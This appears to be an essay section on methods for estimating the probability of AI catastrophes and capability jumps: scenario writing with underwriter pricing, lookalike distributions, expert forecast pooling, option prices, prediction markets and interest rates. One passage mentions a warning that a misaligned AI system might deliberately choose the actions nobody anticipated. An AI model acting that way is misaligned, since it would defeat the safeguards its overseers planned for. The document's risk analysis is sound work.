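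A reverse stress test identifies what to worry about but not how much to worry. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, proposes a way to add probabilities. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its estimate of total risk, publishes it, and starts again with a new story.

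The model for this is a US terrorism insurance scheme in which the Treasury asks insurers what they would lose in specific attacks that have never happened. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Because the Treasury asks mainly about losses if the attack occurs, the scheme is good evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from an imaginary event, but not that they can estimate its probability, which is the harder half of the proposal.

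If underwriters think a scenario has a rate of λ a year and an average loss of ξ, it adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who takes no part in organised speculation, and who would have thought of the scenario with probability π, underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a scenario with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a $40 billion loss, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and an analyst with a π of 0.3 underestimates it by $140 million on average.

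This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimate the rate fivefold, they put the expected loss at $1 billion, and their error of $800 million is far larger than the other analyst's. *Dark Speculation* relies on sceptical underwriters, working separately from the writers, to mark down inflated scenarios. This separation is a sensible safeguard, but underwriters normally learn to be accurate by comparing their estimates with claims, and there are no claims from AI catastrophes.

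Choosing the level of detail is also difficult. The chance of an attack on a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so each story has to stand for a class of similar events. If two classes overlap, adding their expected losses counts some of the risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues also assume that catastrophes arrive independently, though they recognise one attack may well lead to others. They warn that a misaligned AI system might choose precisely the actions nobody had imagined, and that criminals could learn from published stories. They report no trial of the method, and say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it. A small trial on AI capability would need few resources. One group could describe possible breakthroughs in training methods, and another could estimate the chance and size of the resulting jump within six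 months. Most of these forecasts would resolve soon enough to score.

### Borrowed distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes filling data gaps with "lookalike" distributions. An analyst who has no failure data for an AI system borrows the distribution for a similar system, such as older warehouse robots. The analyst then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a fat-tailed distribution, and revises the parameters as real data arrive.

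Perrier illustrates this with a simulated delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The simulation uses assumed parameters, not AI data. In one version, replacing all three stages with AI cuts the 95 per cent VaR from 42.8 to 30.6 but raises the ES from 50.5 to 63.1, because failures become rarer but worse. In another version, where each stage moves between working and failed states, AI raises the VaR from 91 to 167. The two versions are built differently, so their levels are not comparable, but even the direction of the change in VaR differs between them.

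One of the assumptions also does the opposite of what Perrier intends. Ordinary errors in the AI's demand forecasts have a standard deviation of 10, while the supposedly extreme errors come from a distribution with a mean of only 3.7. About 32 per cent of the ordinary errors are larger than 10 in size, but only about 5 per cent of the extreme ones are. An analyst with real data would notice this quickly, but a mistake in the tail can easily go unnoticed when there are no data to check it against.

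A warehouse soon produces such data. After 1,000 pickings with no extreme failure, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below 0.3 per cent. After seven half-years without an extreme jump in AI capability, a forecaster could say with the same confidence only that the chance per half-year was below 35 per cent. The estimate for capability jumps therefore depends mostly on the choice of lookalike. One candidate, AI Impacts' survey of other technologies, gave very different probabilities depending on whether the forecaster counted years or records.

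### Expert forecasts and their tails

Experts can use information that no data series contains, such as which training methods look promising. But published forecasts often give only a median, which reveals very little about the tail. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

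Forecasts with the same median, 24 years away, can imply very different chances of the event happening early. If the event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, the chance that it happens within two years is 5.6 per cent. If the forecast is instead a normal distribution, that chance is 1.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 years and about 0.01 per cent with a standard deviation of 6 years.

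Other forecasts from 2026 are much more aggressive. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, but a median of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts and the Institute's cover different events. Some of the gap may also reflect newer evidence, because the Institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. For a safety team planning for 2028, Erdil's 20 per cent chance matters far more than his 2040 median.

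### Why averaging can thin or fatten the tail

Pooling several experts' forecasts usually improves accuracy, but the pooling method can change a tail probability severalfold. If seven of ten experts give a dangerous jump a 1 per cent chance and three give it 20 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 6.7 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 2.6 per cent.

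The same problem arises with whole distributions. Suppose one expert expects a gain of 10 ECI points next year and another expects 20, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 4. Averaging the probabilities they give each outcome, which is called a linear pool, preserves their disagreement and raises the standard deviation to 6.4. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a normal distribution around 15 points, still with a standard deviation of 4.

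| Method | 95% threshold | Chance of a gain above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | 16.6 points | Below 0.0001% |
| Second expert alone | 26.6 points | 0.6% |
| Average of probabilities | 25.1 points | 0.3% |
| Average of quantiles | 21.6 points | 0.009% |

The linear pool is the right choice if the experts rely on different theories and one of the theories is correct. Averaging quantiles treats their disagreement as noise that should cancel out. Experts disagree about AI mostly over theory, such as whether automated research will run short of computing power, so a safety team has good reason to prefer the linear pool.

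Even that pooled estimate can be too low. Suppose a jump has a base rate of 5 per cent, and two experts each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 20 per cent. Any average of the two estimates is 20 per cent, but each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so someone who had both would put the chance at 54 per cent. In practice, people who forecast AI read many of the same charts and papers, so their evidence overlaps and the right estimate is somewhere between 20 and 54 per cent. A panel that shares its reasons before voting can judge the overlap better than a formula can.

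### How well experts have done

The largest test so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants forecast how fast AI would progress on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was faster than most of them expected. Superforecasters had given the four eventual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For a gold medal by 2025, which AI systems achieved in July of that year, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

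If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But similar advances in training helped with all of them. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the four probabilities. The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about how wrong the tails of their forecasts were than four independent misses would be.

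Experts sometimes overestimate progress too. Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 now looks too high, so shifting every expert forecast upwards would be a crude correction. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods that check experts' calibration. For example, a panel's organisers could backtest each expert's thresholds on many short-term results and give more weight to experts whose thresholds had held up.

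### Probabilities from option prices

People who trade on their forecasts lose money when they are wrong, so market prices may contain better information than surveys. Options are especially useful for estimating tails. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $100, and one-year calls cost $1.20 with a strike of $150 and $1.14 with a strike of $151. Buying the first and selling the second costs 6 cents. The pair pays $1 if the share ends the year above $151 and nothing if it ends below $150. Ignoring interest, the market-implied chance that the share rises by about 50 per cent or more is therefore 6 per cent. In 1978, Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to recover the whole implied distribution of the share's future price from the prices of calls at many strikes.

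These probabilities include a risk premium, because people value a dollar more in some outcomes than in others. If traders think an AI boom has a 10 per cent chance and expect it to make them rich, so that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them, the option price implies 5.3 per cent. If they instead expect the boom to cost them their jobs, so that a dollar would be worth twice as much, the price implies 18 per cent. An analyst cannot get the real probability from the price without knowing who would gain from the boom.

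Prices of options on AI companies also reflect profits rather than capability. A large jump could make a company's shares fall if rivals copied the advance quickly or a government restricted the model.

### Prediction markets and small probabilities

A prediction market avoids some of these problems because it can sell a contract on the event itself. If the contract pays $1 when a model passes a stated ECI score by December, a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 per cent.

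The method works worst for small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance within a year but its contract costs 4 cents. A trader who sells the contract has to set aside 96 cents for a year to make an average profit of 3 cents, a return of about 3 per cent. If the exchange pays no interest and a bank deposit pays 4 per cent, the trade is not worth making. On these assumptions, the price could reach 4.8 cents before anyone had a reason to correct it, so a price of 4 cents would be little evidence of whether the risk was 1 per cent or 4 per cent.

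Contract prices understate the probability of distant events because traders discount payments that are years away. At 4 per cent interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today. With contracts on "AGI", people could also dispute whether the event has happened. A contract on whether a published score will reach a given level by a date within the next year would be much easier to interpret.

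### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look for expectations about AI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save. If they expected AI to kill them, they would also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. A standard formula for the real rate is

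r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 per cent. If people confidently expected growth of 30 per cent a year, the rate would be 31 per cent. Long-term real rates were far below that in 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years.

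That is a reasonable argument against a confident consensus, but it has little to say about a tail. Suppose there is a probability p that within ten years AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that an extra dollar is worthless to them. A ten-year bond then has no value to its owner in those cases, so its price today falls by the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p)/10

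The increase is only 0.5 percentage points for a p of 5 per cent and 2.2 points for 20 per cent. This calculation is simplified, and the effect is smaller if a dollar keeps some value after the boom. Real yields on ten-year American government bonds rose by about 2.5 points in 2022 alone, mainly because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. An analyst could not pick out a 5 per cent chance of transformative AI among movements of that size, or tell from the yield whether investors feared the event or hoped for it.

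Expectations about AI could even push interest rates down. Workers who fear that AI will replace them may save more, and the people who own most of the bonds may not be the ones who expect to get rich.

Some payoffs are also impossible to collect. A trader who is certain of extinction in ten years can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet makes money only if other investors come to share that view while there is still time to spend the profit. The trader could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks limit how much people can borrow and want repayments long before the ten years are up. So traders who see the danger clearly may still have no profitable way to move the price.
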